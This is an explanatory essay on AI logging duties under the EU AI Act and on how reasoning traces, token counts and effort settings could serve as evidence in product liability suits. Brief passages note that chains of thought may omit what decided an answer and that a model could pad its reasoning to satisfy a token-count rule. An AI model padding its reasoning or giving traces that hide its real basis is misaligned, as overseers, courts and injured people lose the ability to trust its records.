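The recitals add that a product breaks mandatory safety rules if it lacks a legally required logging function. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and letting deployers monitor its operation. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under *Article 19*, and deployers must do the same under *Article 26*.

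These duties haven't started. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A dosing app that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes the three purposes but no format or specific fields, except for some biometric identification systems. For those, Article 12 requires logs of the start and end time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. No system has to record a token count, an effort setting or a chain of thought, so leaving them out would not by itself trigger the presumption of defect.

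Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a lawsuit. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know or should know about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could lawfully delete its logs long before that period ends. US courts, though, can penalize a company for deleting logs when it knows a lawsuit is likely.

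### What each record could prove

An insurer or app maker that wants to keep more than the minimum has several options:

| Record | What it can help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | The model hit its limit, or its reasoning was unusually short or long | Nothing about what it considered |
| Effort setting and model version | What the deployer chose | Doesn't show whether another choice would have been better |
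| Full chain of thought | Which facts and warnings appeared in the text | May omit what decided the answer, and contains private information |
| Exact input and model version | Whether other settings would have avoided the mistake, through reruns | Useless once nobody can run the model |

The token count is the easiest record to keep and the least informative. It is useful mainly when the model ran out of tokens, because a deployer that saw this happen often and never raised the limit could look careless. The effort setting is better evidence of care because it records the defendant's own decision. It has to be kept with the model version, since the same level means different things on different models.

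A full reasoning chain of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of plain text, so a million of them would fit on an ordinary laptop. The main drawbacks of keeping them are that they can contain medical or financial details and could help the other side in court. Piochi's call to log reasoning traces in regulated applications makes sense for decisions such as insulin doses, where a single mistake can injure somebody, but much less sense for every question someone asks a chatbot.

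Logs of the model's activity can also miss mistakes by the people working with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current logs focus on events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the insurer's case, a record of who reviewed the refusal, what they saw and how long they took could be more useful evidence than the model's entire chain of thought.

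### Chains of thought in court

Courts have barely begun to deal with this kind of evidence. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first court order that directly addresses how to authenticate an AI agent's log, meaning how to show that the log is what its owner claims.

The closest rulings concern prompts. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a Connecticut magistrate judge ruled in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil in May 2026 that an expert's use of AI to narrow down a large set of documents was part of the expert's methodology, and therefore discoverable by the other side. Another firm, Spencer Fane, reports that the order to produce the prompts was on hold pending an objection, and that courts in New York and Texas have protected AI prompts and outputs that a party used to prepare its case. That protection would probably not cover the reasoning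 of a model that an insurer uses to decide claims, because deciding claims is part of the insurer's ordinary business.

In March 2026, Failure First, a research project on AI failures, produced the most direct analysis of reasoning traces as evidence. It concludes that US litigants can obtain the traces from each other as they would other electronic records, and that courts will probably admit them as business records. When a model's reasoning is hidden, the deployer has no traces to hand over, so the claimant would have to subpoena the developer. How courts will handle that is unsettled.

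This source is weak on EU law. It cites the wrong article of the product liability directive and treats the list of log contents for biometric systems as if it applied to every high-risk system. Its account of US procedure is more conventional, but it may overstate what admission requires. Business records are an exception to the rule against hearsay, but ComplexDiscovery cites cases for the view that a machine's output isn't hearsay at all, because hearsay requires a person. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would instead apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence.

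Failure First is most useful on what a trace would prove once a court admits it. Suppose the dosing model's chain of thought includes the facts that the patient has kidney disease and that the usual dose would be too high, but the model recommends that dose anyway. This proves that the app's own system contained a warning before the patient took the insulin, so a court could ask why the maker had no check to catch such warnings. It doesn't prove that the model knew it was doing harm, and no court has decided whether a model can know anything in the legal sense. Nor does it prove why the model chose the dose, since chains of thought often omit what led to the answer.

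A long reasoning chain could hurt the company that produced it, because more text gives a claimant more chances to find a warning that nobody acted on. If courts also treated length as a sign of care, companies would have a reason to report large token counts while keeping as little of the text as possible.

### A safe harbour for long reasoning

A legislature could try to make the law more predictable with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from negligence claims if it meets a stated condition. Suppose the condition is that the model uses at least 10,000 reasoning tokens per decision. This has some appeal for a small clinic, which can easily choose a setting but can't test thousands of cases.

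However, the rule would protect the wrong conduct. The insurer in the first example could meet it by spending $0.05 per claim on 5,000 more tokens of reasoning. Suppose it could also pay a nurse $5 to check each claim the model would refuse, and that this would lower the chance of a mistake on those claims by one percentage point. The check would prevent $50 of expected loss per claim, so Hand's formula would clearly require it, but the safe harbour would let the insurer skip it. The insurer could also meet the rule with a model that pads its reasoning to 10,000 tokens, or one that makes more mistakes when it reasons for that long.

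EU countries couldn't add such a rule to product liability law, because the directive doesn't let them adopt stricter or looser provisions unless it says otherwise. A mandatory minimum in safety law could give manufacturers a defence, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. If the law required 10,000 tokens and the dosing app gave a dangerous answer because the model had reasoned for too long, its maker could use that defence against the patient.

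It would be better to base a rebuttable presumption of care on testing. A deployer could earn the presumption by comparing several effort settings on cases like its own, recording the mistakes at each one, considering those results when choosing a setting, and repeating the test when the model changed. Small deployers could rely on tests the developer published for the same kind of work. A dishonest deployer could still pick easy test cases, so the claimant would need access to the cases as well as the results.
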